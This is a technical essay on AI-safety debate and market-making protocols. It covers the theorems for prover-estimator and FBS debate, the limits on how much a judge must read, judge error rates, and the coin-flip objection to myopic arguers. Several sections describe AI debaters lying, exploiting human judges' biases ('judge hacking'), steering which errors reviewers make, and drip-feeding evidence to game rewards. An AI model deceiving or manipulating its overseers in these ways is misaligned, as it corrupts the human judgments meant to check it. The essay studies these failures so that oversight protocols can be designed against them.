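### How an honest prover gets paid

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the largest possible payments at the successive stages are 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose the main claim is true, Alice says so, and Bob gives it a probability of 0 percent. Alice misses out on her first payment of 1/256.

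Bob now has to give numbers for the subclaims. If they are accurate, they imply that the main claim is true, and Alice, who said that his 0 percent was too low, collects the full 1/64. To avoid this, he has to make the verdict come out false every time, and with ρ = 4 that takes an error of at least 1/4 on some subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim. He can dilute the error again, to 1/16 at the next level and 1/64 at the last, but at the last level a person's judgment counts in full, so he still loses 1/64. Wherever he stops lying, he has lost 1/64 to avoid losing 1/256.

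The payments have to grow as fast as Bob can dilute his error, which is why the same ρ appears in both places and why an honest Alice can count on so little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the following for questions of n bits.

**Theorem (corrected version).** *Completeness: if an honest Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and all her splits are stable with constant ρ, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Soundness: for any fixed Alice there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly. His size is on the order of q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η² steps, each of which may consult Alice.*

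η is the slack a trainer tolerates. Soundness doesn't require stability, because Alice can't earn much by lying even when her argument is unstable, though she may earn too little for telling the truth.

### A faint signal and a steep cost

For ρ = 4 and d = 3, the guaranteed reward is 1/256, or about 0.004, while a single payment can be as large as 1. An Alice who is always right may earn only 0.0004 more than one who is right 90 percent of the time. If Bob's last estimate is 50 percent, the final payment is plus or minus 0.5, and a trainer would need to average about 16,000 debates to reduce the random error to 1/256.

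The players also have to come very close to the equilibrium. Suppose Alice's knowledge and the stability of her arguments may each fail on 1 percent of questions. To guarantee that she is wrong on fewer than 5 percent, the proof requires both players to be within 1/25,600 of the best payoff available to them, and η to be that small too. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models on a version of this game, but the models did not learn it.

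Since η appears squared in the bound on Bob's size, the bound grows quickly with the number of subclaims and rounds of splitting. A split with ρ = 4 needs at least four subclaims. With exactly four, and the values above, the bound is about 10^14 steps for each bit of the question. A fifth subclaim multiplies it by 10, and a fourth round of splitting by 28. With 99 subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) alone exceeds 10^89. These are upper limits with unspecified constants, and a trained Bob might need far fewer steps. But the theorem doesn't show that splitting a claim into many parts, the natural way to make an argument robust, is practical.

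### Measuring sensitivity directly

In October 2026, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a protocol that does not use Bob's probabilities. They call it FBS debate, after fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many queries an algorithm must make.

Li and colleagues use the example of an AI system that carries out a social science research project. The system has made a statistical assumption, and Alice claims the assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept her claim if most of the published papers on the matter are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says 66 of them are sound and support her claim.

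1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and marks each true or false. Her marks must give her answer under the agreed combining rule, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her marks. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her mark for it, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
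5. After d splits, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if the judgment agrees with her mark.

The rule must also reject any split that people can't verify. A person must be able to see that a majority of sound papers would settle the question, even without knowing which papers are sound.

The main claim is false only if Alice has mismarked enough papers to change the majority. If she marked 66 of 99 papers as supporting the claim and it is false, at least 17 of those 66 marks must be wrong, because 50 correct ones would still be a majority. Bob can therefore pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, about 26 percent, of finding a wrong one. He ignores the other 33 because mistakes there would only strengthen the claim.

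For combining rules other than a vote, Bob solves a linear program, which is a standard kind of optimization problem. He gives each subclaim i a weight t_i and chooses the weights to

minimize t_1 + t_2 + … + t_q,

subject to t_i ≥ 0, and to a total weight of at least 1 on every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the verdict.

The smallest possible total is the sensitivity, and Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its share of the total. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the rest get 0, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9.

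The weights need not be equal. Suppose a claim holds if one key experiment is sound and at least two of three supporting studies are too, and Alice marks all four as sound. An error about the experiment is enough to overturn the claim, so the experiment needs a weight of 1. Errors about any two supporting studies also overturn it, so each study needs a weight of 1/2. The weights total 2.5, and Bob picks in proportion to them, choosing the experiment 40 percent of the time and each study 20 percent. If Alice is lying about the claim, he has at least a 40 percent chance of picking a false subclaim. If he picked uniformly, he would miss a lie about the experiment alone three times out of four.

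Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual is the problem of finding how often someone could overturn the verdict while making each subclaim wrong only rarely. The corrected definition of stability is based on the same problem, so ρ is the same number in both protocols. For the five reports, weights of 1/3 each again give 5/3.

| Support for the claim | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance that Bob picks a false subclaim |
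|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 papers, 99 marked as supporting | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |
| Majority of 99 papers, 66 marked as supporting | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| Majority of 99 papers, 50 marked as supporting | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| All 99 subclaims must hold (a plain AND) | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |

A plain AND of q subclaims has a sensitivity of exactly q, and Bob can do no better than pick one subclaim at random. An argument that wins its vote 50 to 49 is about half as sensitive as a chain of 99 necessary steps, and a limit of ρ = 4 excludes both.

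### The chance of catching a lie

**Theorem (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen).** *If Alice's answer to the main question is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever her strategy.*

To see why, suppose Alice's current answer in some round is wrong and she passes both checks. Some of her marks must be wrong, since correct marks would give the correct answer. Correcting all the wrong marks would change the verdict, so together they form one of the sets in Bob's linear program, and their total weight is at least 1. The total weight of all the subclaims is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrongly marked one with probability at least 1/ρ, in which case the next round also starts with a false answer from Alice. After d rounds, the chance that she has already lost or is still defending a false answer is at least ρ^(−d). If she is still defending one, the person's judgment goes against her.

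With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this probability is 1/64. An honest Alice whose splits stay within the limit never loses if the judge makes no mistakes, so a single loss proves the answer wrong. Repeating the debate 293 times catches a wrong answer with probability 99 percent. If every split has 99 parts, the full tree has 970,299 final claims, but each of the 293 debates needs only one human judgment and requires Alice to mark only 297 subclaims.

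### Why repeated halving saves nothing

Long computations are the natural application for recursive debate, and they get no benefit from this. To check a computation of T steps, Alice can claim that the first half is correct and that the second half is correct, then halve again. Both halves must hold, so this is an AND of two subclaims with ρ = 2. It takes log₂T halvings to reach a single step, so

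ρ^d = 2^(log₂T) = T.

For a computation of about a million steps, 20 halvings give Bob a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the faulty step, the same as if he picked a step at random. As in the factoring example, splitting into more parts does not change this. In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of 1/(2T) for the same computation, or about one two-millionth of a point.

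The saving comes entirely from the gap between q, the number of parts, and ρ, the sensitivity. A two-thirds majority of 99 papers has 99 parts and a sensitivity of about 4, whereas an AND has no gap and so no saving.

### A limit that no cleverer protocol can beat

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible. Suppose every split in a tree of claims has sensitivity at least ρ. A checker can see the whole tree, compute for as long as it likes and talk to Alice, but can ask only m questions about what a person would say. Then there is another situation in which the main claim has the opposite answer, yet the checker's chance of accepting differs from its chance in the real situation by at most m/ρ^d. When every claim must hold, this is the m/q^d limit from the discussion of obfuscated arguments.

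The proof uses the linear program in reverse, starting from how often the checker asks about each final claim. Because the whole tree has sensitivity at least ρ^d, some set of final claims would overturn the main claim, and the checker asks about at least one of them with probability at most m/ρ^d. Changing the human answers on exactly that set flips the main claim, but a checker that asks about none of those claims gets the same answers as before.

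Any checker needs at least 58 questions to be right 95 percent of the time in both situations when ρ = 4 and d = 3. FBS debate needs 191 debates for the same reliability. As ρ and d increase, the two numbers grow at the same rate.

This limit still applies to doubly-efficient debate, even though that protocol puts only one question to a person. The limit also includes the questions that Bob answers by predicting what people would say, and in doubly-efficient debate he may have to go through all q^d final claims that way.

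The proof treats human judgment as a black box and assumes that every final claim poses a different question. Much more may be possible without the black-box premise. Chen and colleagues consider judgments that follow a low-degree polynomial, a function whose values at some points constrain its values elsewhere. Their verifier then needs to ask only one question, even if the computation depends on every answer. An ordinary database can be converted into this form, but nobody has suggested how to convert a person's judgment. Li and colleagues also think it implausible that the classical single-prover methods for PSPACE will carry over to human judgment.

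A more ordinary solution is for Bob to use knowledge of the subject, as an expert does when deciding which parts of a paper to check for errors. If Bob has a good sense of where mistakes tend to lie, he can beat ρ^(−d) on the questions people actually ask, though no one has yet proved by how much.

### What the newer protocol gains

Prover-estimator debate limits Alice's payoff only on average over the training questions, so she could still win reliably on some false claims if she lost enough on others. In FBS debate, every false claim carries at least the ρ^(−d) risk. Li and colleagues also replace the Stackelberg guarantee with dominant strategies, so Bob's best strategy is the same whatever strategy Alice uses.

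The recipe also lets Bob know less. He no longer has to meet Irving's condition that he know what Alice knows, because a random pick works even if Alice knows exactly where her lie is. He doesn't have to judge whether any subclaim is true, and his work no longer includes the factor 2^(3q). The full linear program can have an enormous number of constraints, but for a majority vote the solution is obvious from symmetry.

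Bob's role is so small that a short program could play it whenever the linear program is manageable. The rest of the protocol is a method of weighted spot checks, similar to the single-prover approach of Chen and colleagues. They require that a small fraction of wrong answers never changes the result, which implies low sensitivity with equal weights on all the answers. The main differences are that FBS debate can use unequal weights and lets Alice build her argument as she goes, while the single-prover protocols fix the entire computation at the start.

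None of this enlarges the set of questions that debate can settle. Both protocols handle exactly the arguments with low sensitivity.

### True arguments that both protocols refuse

A correct proof of 1,000 lines, all of which the conclusion needs, has a sensitivity of 1,000. If FBS debate limits sensitivity to 4, Alice loses as soon as she presents this proof. The trainer can raise the limit to 1,000 to allow it, but then Bob catches a false proof only one time in a thousand.

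Prover-estimator debate also rejects proofs that fail if a single line is wrong, though less openly. Bob can give the theorem 0 percent and every line 99.9 percent by forecasting that exactly one line is wrong. An honest Alice can then earn only 0.001 for pointing out that a line deserved 100 percent, when with one split and ρ = 4 she should have been able to count on 1/16. An Alice whose proof has one wrong line that nobody can find earns 0, so the payoffs barely distinguish a correct proof from a flawed one.

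Li and colleagues defend the restriction on the ground that an argument deserves suspicion anyway if it depends on fuzzy human judgment at every step and fails when any one judgment is wrong. They have a point, since 1,000 independent judgments that are each 99.9 percent likely to be right have only a 37 percent chance of all being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the restriction to dropping one study at a time from a scientific meta-analysis to see whether the conclusion survives. The defence is weaker for mathematics, where long chains of necessary steps are normal and each step can be close to certain. A proof checker can verify a formal proof line by line, but it can't do this for a long informal argument about, say, the security of a large program.

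The 2025 work offered a way to convert such arguments. If each judgment at the bottom of the tree has enough independent evidence behind it, Alice can replace the judgment with a majority vote over that evidence. This idea goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent, and a 2026 forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, formalizes this concern.

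Under the corrected measure, voting doesn't help even when the evidence is independent, because the measure allows for errors that coincide. If each of the 1,000 lines is decided by a vote among five reports, the sensitivity rises from 1,000 to about 1,667. If the vote is instead among three separate proofs of 1,000 lines each, the sensitivity is 1,500, since a liar needs to plant only one mistake in each of two proofs. Three independent proofs are still a good reason to believe a theorem, but that reason depends on knowing where the proofs came from, which this kind of protocol doesn't use.

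### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who ran the experiments in which obfuscated arguments first appeared, praised the formal work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem in practice. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, asked why not. The paper shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness, and he expected that to be new to most people who knew of the problem.

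Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem, since a protocol can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had asked for a way to tell large, fragile, honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and she didn't think the protocol solved their original examples. The October protocol doesn't meet this objection either, because it rejects fragile arguments whether or not they are honest. Its lower bound supports her view by showing that black-box questions alone can't distinguish honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones.

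She thinks obfuscation might still be rare in practice, either because obfuscated false arguments are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because a compact, stable argument usually supports what a model has learned. She also writes that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thinks counterexamples to the general claim are easy to find, and cites Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing paired texts.

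The other possibility is a protocol that detects when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. Someone who understands why the Miller-Rabin test works can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about it is right, but nobody has a similar understanding of which interval contains a factor. A protocol that used this difference would accept long, fragile arguments whose structure the debaters understand, and it would have to go beyond black-box questions.

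Irving agreed with Barnes and said that the experiments since hers had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. His team hoped to run more debates with human participants and build datasets that probe for obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply, and she wanted the standard to be whether they get the answer right very reliably, rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. In reply to another commenter, Irving stressed that stability is of little use unless Alice also knows the answers to her subclaims. Algebraic encodings can give almost any computation plenty of redundant evidence, but in a form that no practical model could evaluate.

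Pfau proposed a test of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X and argue about whether it uses theorem Y, while the judge sees only the debate. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't show which proof is the textbook's. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence for that would look like.

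## Short debates and judges who read little or make mistakes

A limit on the "rounds" of a debate could restrict the number of exchanges between the debaters, the length of the transcript they write, or the amount of it that the judge reads. These can differ greatly. Doubly-efficient debate, for example, has one exchange and a judge who reads a few lines, but its transcript is as long as the whole computation.

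### How little the judge has to read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced **debate query complexity**, which counts only the bits the judge reads. For a yes-or-no question about an n-bit input, it is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript combined, that a judge must read for the honest debater to always be able to force the right verdict. The judge may choose each bit based on the bits already read, and the transcript can be any length.

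Suppose a circuit of s gates answers the question, and each gate combines two bits by a simple rule such as AND or OR. Alice claims the answer is no.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob points to a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads Bob's pointer and the three values at that gate, and checks the rule.

If the answer is yes, Alice must break the rule at some gate, because a circuit with no mistakes gives the right answer. If the answer is no, she can fill in every gate correctly, and Bob has no mistake to point to. Pointing to one of s gates takes log₂ s bits and checking that gate takes three more, so the debate query complexity is at most log₂ s + 3. For a million gates, this is about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this method cross-examination, although it doesn't use saved copies of debaters as the OpenAI experiments did.

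The debaters can also work backward through the circuit from the final gate, taking turns to name the input that explains each output, until they reach a single bit of the original question. This keeps the transcript short, but the judge has to read all of it. For a circuit of about a million gates, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Moves | Transcript | Judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk down a circuit with 20 layers | 20 moves of one bit | 20 bits | 21 bits |
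| Walk down a circuit with 10,000 layers | 10,000 moves of one bit | 10,000 bits | 10,001 bits |
| Write out every gate | One long message and one reply | About a million bits | 23 bits |

In principle, judges lose no power by reading so little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that judges who read on the order of log n bits can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the help of a polynomially long string that can depend only on the input's length. In one half of the proof, the debaters hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the computation that the original judge would have performed on the transcript, and Bob points to an error in it.

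The other half follows from a counting argument. A judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most about 2^ℓ different places across all the ways the reading could go. If ℓ is on the order of log n, the debaters can drop everything else and still have a valid debate of polynomial length. By the same count, a question that depends on all of a million input bits requires the judge to read at least 20 bits. If the judge chooses the places at random and may err up to a third of the time, this minimum falls by at most three bits.

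The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, that the judge never misreads a bit, and that the transcript may be as long as the computation. If each bit had a 1 percent chance of being misread, the judge would read all 23 correctly only 79 percent of the time. Alice also needs to know the judge's circuit to write out the gates, and nobody has a circuit for human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and judges with opaque workings among their open problems.

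The 23 bits also do not correspond to a few seconds of a person's attention. The last round decided the debate in the OpenAI experiments, but Barnes and colleagues let judges read the earlier rounds too, because the judges might not have understood the final claims without them.

A transcript can also be too short to state what the debaters disagree about. Suppose the dispute concerns a computation whose memory is larger than the whole transcript. Alice can describe its state at the halfway point only vaguely, and many exact states fit her description, so Bob can't tell which half contains the error. Barnes and colleagues addressed this by letting Bob ask saved copies of Alice for single bits of the exact state, outside the main debate and without using the judge's time. Bob can then locate the faulty step if the copies agree, or show the judge the contradiction if they don't. In the idealized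 game, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions.

### Claims that run out of rounds

The effect of a limit on exchanges depends on what the debaters may say. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyzed debates in which each statement reveals one fact and the judge hears at most N facts from each side. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, either debater can reveal them all, so the true answer wins, but if it depends on N + 1, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

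In one of Kovařík and Carey's hard cases, the judge must decide whether an odd number of switches is on. A judge who considers on and off equally likely stays at 50 percent as long as one switch remains hidden, so a debater who benefits from the judge's uncertainty leaves one switch unmentioned. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, a judge needs only about 25 bits to settle the same question for a million switches, because Alice can make claims about large groups of switches and Bob can challenge them. Kovařík and Carey left such claims out of their simple model but expected them to be critical to debate's success.

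Kovařík and Carey also describe stalling. In the Bali debate, a debater who raises the passport objection in the final statement wins because no time is left to mention the expedited service. An objection that takes one statement to make but three of the honest side's turns to answer is even worse. They suggest swapping the speaking order to look for a warning sign. If the swap changes the debaters' rewards much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

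Letting debaters make larger claims creates a different problem, because a chain of supporting claims may never reach one the judge can check. Suppose a judge can't add, but knows that raising a number by 1 raises the sum by 1, and that adding 0 changes nothing. Alice claims that 500 + 500 = 1,000 because 500 + 499 = 999, which holds because 500 + 498 = 998, and so on. Bob claims that the sum is 1,001 because 500 + 501 = 1,002, which holds because 500 + 502 = 1,003, and so on.

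Every link in both chains is valid. Alice's chain ends at 500 + 0 = 500, which the judge can check, and Bob's never ends. But if the debate stops after ten steps, Alice has reached the claim that 500 + 490 = 990, Bob has reached the claim that 500 + 510 = 1,011, and the judge has no reason to prefer either. Circular support has the same effect when the circle is longer than the debate, though the opponent can point out a shorter one.

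If the judge can check sums of single digits, Alice can avoid this problem by adding column by column, which takes three steps. The guarantee for FBS debate has the same requirement, since an honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument reaches, within d splits, claims that a person can judge.

The 2019 rules let Bob drag the debate into his endless chain. When several objections were in dispute, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which to pursue, as a deliberately pessimistic assumption. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano changed the incentive by charging debaters points to choose the next claim. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and each choice costs 0.02. Alice pays 0.06 for her three columns and wins. Bob can keep paying without ever reaching a claim the judge accepts, so he does better not to start. The judge gives no credit to a disputed claim if nobody pays to pursue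 it.

This rule leaves some stalemates. If Alice's only argument has 500 steps, she would have to give up 10 points to win 1, so she doesn't do so either. Neither Bob's lie nor Alice's honesty earns any points. Her best move may be to argue that the question cannot be settled in the time available, which is a smaller claim and often easier to support.

### Who gets the last word

Abram Demski's forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* considers a judge who can be fooled by a bad argument but recovers after hearing a good rebuttal. The judge reacts to each argument as it comes, and the debate stops at random. In an ordinary win-or-lose debate, a debater who has run out of honest arguments should try a dishonest one, because the debate might end before the opponent can rebut it. Demski therefore gives a debater 1 point for a convincing rebuttal, takes 2 points from the debater whose argument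 it defeats, and does not penalize conceding.

Let r be the chance that the debate stops after a given move. A debater gains 1 point for a convincing lie, and an honest opponent defeats the lie if the debate continues, which happens with probability 1 − r. If the debater lost only 1 point when the lie was defeated, lying would yield 1 − (1 − r) = r points on average, which is always better than conceding. With a penalty of 2 points, the average is 1 − 2(1 − r) = 2r − 1, which is negative when r is below one half.

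A commenter pointed out that an honest debater who rebuts a lie also risks 2 points, because the liar may fool the judge again, so the honest debater may prefer to concede. Demski agreed that the post gives little reason to favour these payoffs. If every argument, honest or not, has a persuasive reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can separate honesty from dishonesty. Demski still hopes that such replies are harder to find for honest arguments.

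### A judge who errs at random

Barnes and colleagues observed that honest play is optimal as long as the judge prefers it to any dishonest strategy more than half the time. A judge can meet this condition and still produce a signal too weak to use.

Li and colleagues assume an exact judge, so the estimate that follows is not theirs. It adds random mistakes to FBS debate with ρ = 4 and d = 3, where a lying Alice ends up defending a false final claim with probability p of at least 1/64. Take p to be exactly 1/64, and suppose that the judge gets any final claim wrong with probability e, whether the claim is true or false. A lying Alice who passes Bob's checks then loses in two ways. She may be defending a false claim that the judge gets right, or a true claim that the judge gets wrong:

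loss = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e).

An honest Alice defends only true claims, so she loses with probability e. If e is 5 percent, she loses 5 percent of her debates and a liar loses about 6.4 percent.

Lying is still worse for Alice, as it is for any e below one half, and the gap has only narrowed from 1.6 percentage points with a perfect judge to 1.4. But a single loss no longer proves that Alice lied, so a trainer has to distinguish between two similar loss rates. The last column gives the approximate number of debates needed to pass an honest Alice and reject a lying one, each with 99 percent probability.

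| Judge's error rate | Honest Alice loses | Lying Alice loses | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 293 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.5% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.4% | 5,900 |
| 10% | 10% | 11.3% | 13,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 20.9% | 40,000 |

If the judge errs 5 percent of the time, an honest Alice loses about 295 of the 5,900 debates and a lying Alice loses about 378, so the trainer can set the threshold between them at 334 losses.

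Allowing appeals handles random errors with far fewer human judgments. Whenever a judge rules against Alice, seven new people judge the same final claim and the majority decides. If each errs independently 5 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only about once in 5,000 cases. A single upheld loss is then strong evidence again, and about 310 debates are enough. If Alice is honest, those debates require about 420 human judgments in total, compared with 5,900 without appeals. This reduction depends on people's mistakes being independent.

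### Errors that a debater can steer towards

Asking seven people doesn't help if all seven share the same misconception. Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes random noise in people's answers, which enough sampling can overcome, from systematic error. The theorems about doubly-efficient debate and its single-prover alternative avoid systematic error by definition because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they treat human judgments as the standard of correctness. A misconception that everyone shares therefore counts as true, and a debater who is honest in the debate theorem's sense would defend it.

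Even a protocol designed to tolerate errors can fail if the errors are in the wrong places. Suppose that every true claim in a debate rests on a majority vote among 99 parts, of which 66 are true. After three levels of splitting, there are 970,299 final claims. If people misjudge a random 5 percent of them, or about 48,500, the main verdict is almost certainly still correct. But 17 wrong parts are enough to overturn each majority, so 17³ = 4,913 wrong answers, about half a percent of the total, reverse the main verdict if they are concentrated in the right branches. An honest Alice would then lose about 1.7 percent of her debates, exactly as often as a liar with the same marks would before a perfect judge.

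A dishonest debater can also influence which errors the judge makes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for AI systems exploiting people's prior beliefs and biases. In the calculation with random errors, the judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims for both kinds of Alice. If a lying Alice instead chooses subclaims that people readily believe, they might reject only 3 percent of her true ones. Even if they still recognize 95 percent of her false ones as false, she would then lose about 4.4 percent of her debates, while an honest Alice loses 5 percent. The two would lose equally often if people rejected about 3.6 percent of the lying Alice's true subclaims.

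An honest Alice could also look for easily believed claims, but she has fewer to choose from because hers must all support the truth. More debates would only make the trainer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Training makes this kind of steering more likely. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are worst at catching them. Training penalizes the mistakes reviewers catch, so those that remain are no longer a random sample. An error rate measured before training can therefore be far too optimistic.

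Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone can change human verdicts. Language models wrote six-turn debates about four detective stories with known culprits, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side also argued manipulatively by anchoring the judge on an early impression, using fallacies, adding jargon or padding its case. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a bonus by picking the culprit.

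The manipulations moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. This shift applies to whole debates about ambiguous stories, so it can't be used directly in a formula for narrow final claims. Still, it is about six times the 1.4-point gap between an honest Alice and a liar.

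Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none in the opposite direction, so the average attempt at manipulation may be weaker than the ones they kept. But they instructed the models to use these styles rather than training them against human judges, and such training might produce more effective styles.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. By Kovařík and Carey's test, this would be a bad sign. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so some of the difference may come from the stories.

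Judges who correctly identified the side using manipulation chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others, but only 30 percent of participants identified it. Those who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and Liu and colleagues propose testing whether checklists that direct judges to the evidence improve their accuracy. Irving also looks for part of the remedy in how trainers prepare judges and which questions they ask them, rather than in the rules of the debate game.

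## Market making when information can be released slowly

Unlike debate, market making has no winner. The arguer earns a reward each time it changes the forecast, even if its next argument changes the forecast back, so its total reward depends on both what information it releases and when.

### How the predictor and the arguer earn their rewards

Let p_t be the predictor's forecast at step t, and p* the probability of "yes" that the judge gives after reading all the arguments. In *AI safety via market making*, the predictor's penalty at each step is the cross-entropy

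−p* log p_t − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_t),

which is smallest when p_t equals p*. The arguer's reward for an argument is |p_(t+1) − p_t|, the distance it moved the forecast.

In the Bali example, the forecasts were 0.80, 0.10 and 0.85. If the judge ends at 0.85, the predictor's penalties are 0.43, 1.97 and 0.42, and the arguer earns 0.70 for the passport objection and 0.75 for answering it. Because the first forecast is also scored against the judge's final opinion, the predictor learns to predict that opinion before reading any arguments. For questions with free-text answers, the predictor gives a probability to every possible answer, and the arguer's reward is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

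The name comes from an analogy with a prediction market. Suppose shares that pay $1 if the answer is yes cost p dollars, and shares that pay $1 if it is no cost 1 − p. A trader with a budget of B dollars can do something that changes the probability to p′. By buying the right shares first, the trader can expect to end up with

B × max(p′/p, (1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

When the price of "yes" is 0.80, a trader with $10 who is about to mention the passport problem can buy 50 "no" shares at 20 cents each. Once the probability of yes falls to 0.10, those shares are worth $45. If the price doesn't move even though such traders are free to act, nothing they could say would change it.

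Hubinger assumes here that the market has no spread, so buying and selling prices are equal, and that the trades are too small to move the price. The arguer's reward also only approximates the trader's profit. At a price of 0.90, a trader gains 11 cents per dollar invested by raising the probability to 1 and $1 per dollar invested by lowering it to 0.80, while the arguer earns 0.1 either way.

### Why an arguer that plans ahead would hold back

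An arguer gets more reward by releasing evidence slowly only if doing so makes the forecast go back and forth. If the evidence all points the same way, moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9 earns a total reward of 0.4, whether the arguer uses one argument or four.

Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5 and the arguer knows the answer. If it reveals everything at once, the forecast goes to 0 or 1 and the arguer earns 0.5. Now suppose it can divide its evidence into pieces that each move the forecast by 0.1, up or down with equal probability. The forecast then takes 25 steps on average to reach 0 or 1, and the arguer earns 2.5. With steps of 0.01 it earns 25, and its earnings have no upper limit if the pieces can be arbitrarily small and the number of rounds is unlimited.

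Hubinger found that the procedure resembled Katja Grace's older proposal, "How to buy a truth from a liar", which pays an informant each time it changes the listener's mind. Paul Christiano had concluded that Grace's scheme was unworkable because the informant could split its information into tiny pieces.

A myopic arguer would not do this, because it makes the largest move available now. It should therefore release everything that pushes the forecast in its chosen direction at once. It can still be one-sided. In the Bali example, it raises the passport problem without mentioning the expedited service, because giving both together would move the forecast by only 0.05.

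Hubinger regards the need for myopia as an advantage, because debaters have to plan within a debate but should not plan across debates, and checking where a model's planning stops seems harder than checking whether it plans at all. Under the proposal, a person, helped by the predictor, estimates the probability that each model is planning beyond the current step, and this estimate is added to that model's penalty.

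### The coin-flip objection

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had raised the objection about adding up long lists, doubted that myopia would be enough. In Shah's example, the question is how many of N flipped coins landed heads. The predictor and the arguer can see every coin, but the judge can look at only one coin per argument and counts each coin not yet seen as half a head.

Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 520 of them heads, and the arguer reveals one at random in each of ten rounds. On average, the judge will see 5.2 heads and assume that half of the 990 hidden coins are heads too. The best forecast of the judge's final estimate is therefore 500.2, even though the predictor can see that the truth is 520. Each revealed coin moves the forecast by about half a head, so the arguer earns about 5 points over the ten rounds. It earns these points because its choices are unpredictable.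 If it always revealed heads, the judge would end at 505, the predictor would learn to say 505 immediately, and the arguer would earn nothing.

This example has too few rounds to show all the coins. With enough rounds, the arguer is meant to reveal every coin, so the predictor forecasts 520 from the start. But then the forecast never moves and the arguer earns nothing. Shah suspected that the arguer would do better by sometimes revealing a random coin and sometimes revealing nothing, so that the predictor could never predict with certainty what the judge would see.

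Hubinger replied that this strategy isn't myopic, because the arguer considers how its habits affect what the predictor learns. A myopic arguer in the intended sense treats the predictor as fixed and picks the best argument against it. Shah asked how anyone would train such an arguer. Hubinger suggested ordinary policy-gradient training, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, together with the oversight described above, and conceded that nobody knew whether this would work. Shah guessed that the procedure would not converge to the truth even with unlimited data and model capacity. By contrast, Shah thought one could prove that self-play in debate reaches the Nash equilibrium, since debate is zero-sum.

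Shah seems to have the stronger argument here. If the predictor predicts 520 regardless of what the arguer does, the arguer gets zero reward for every action, which gives it no incentive to keep revealing coins. If it stops, the judge's answers fall to 500 and the predictor learns to predict 500. The arguer is then rewarded for revealing coins again, and the two models could repeat this cycle indefinitely.

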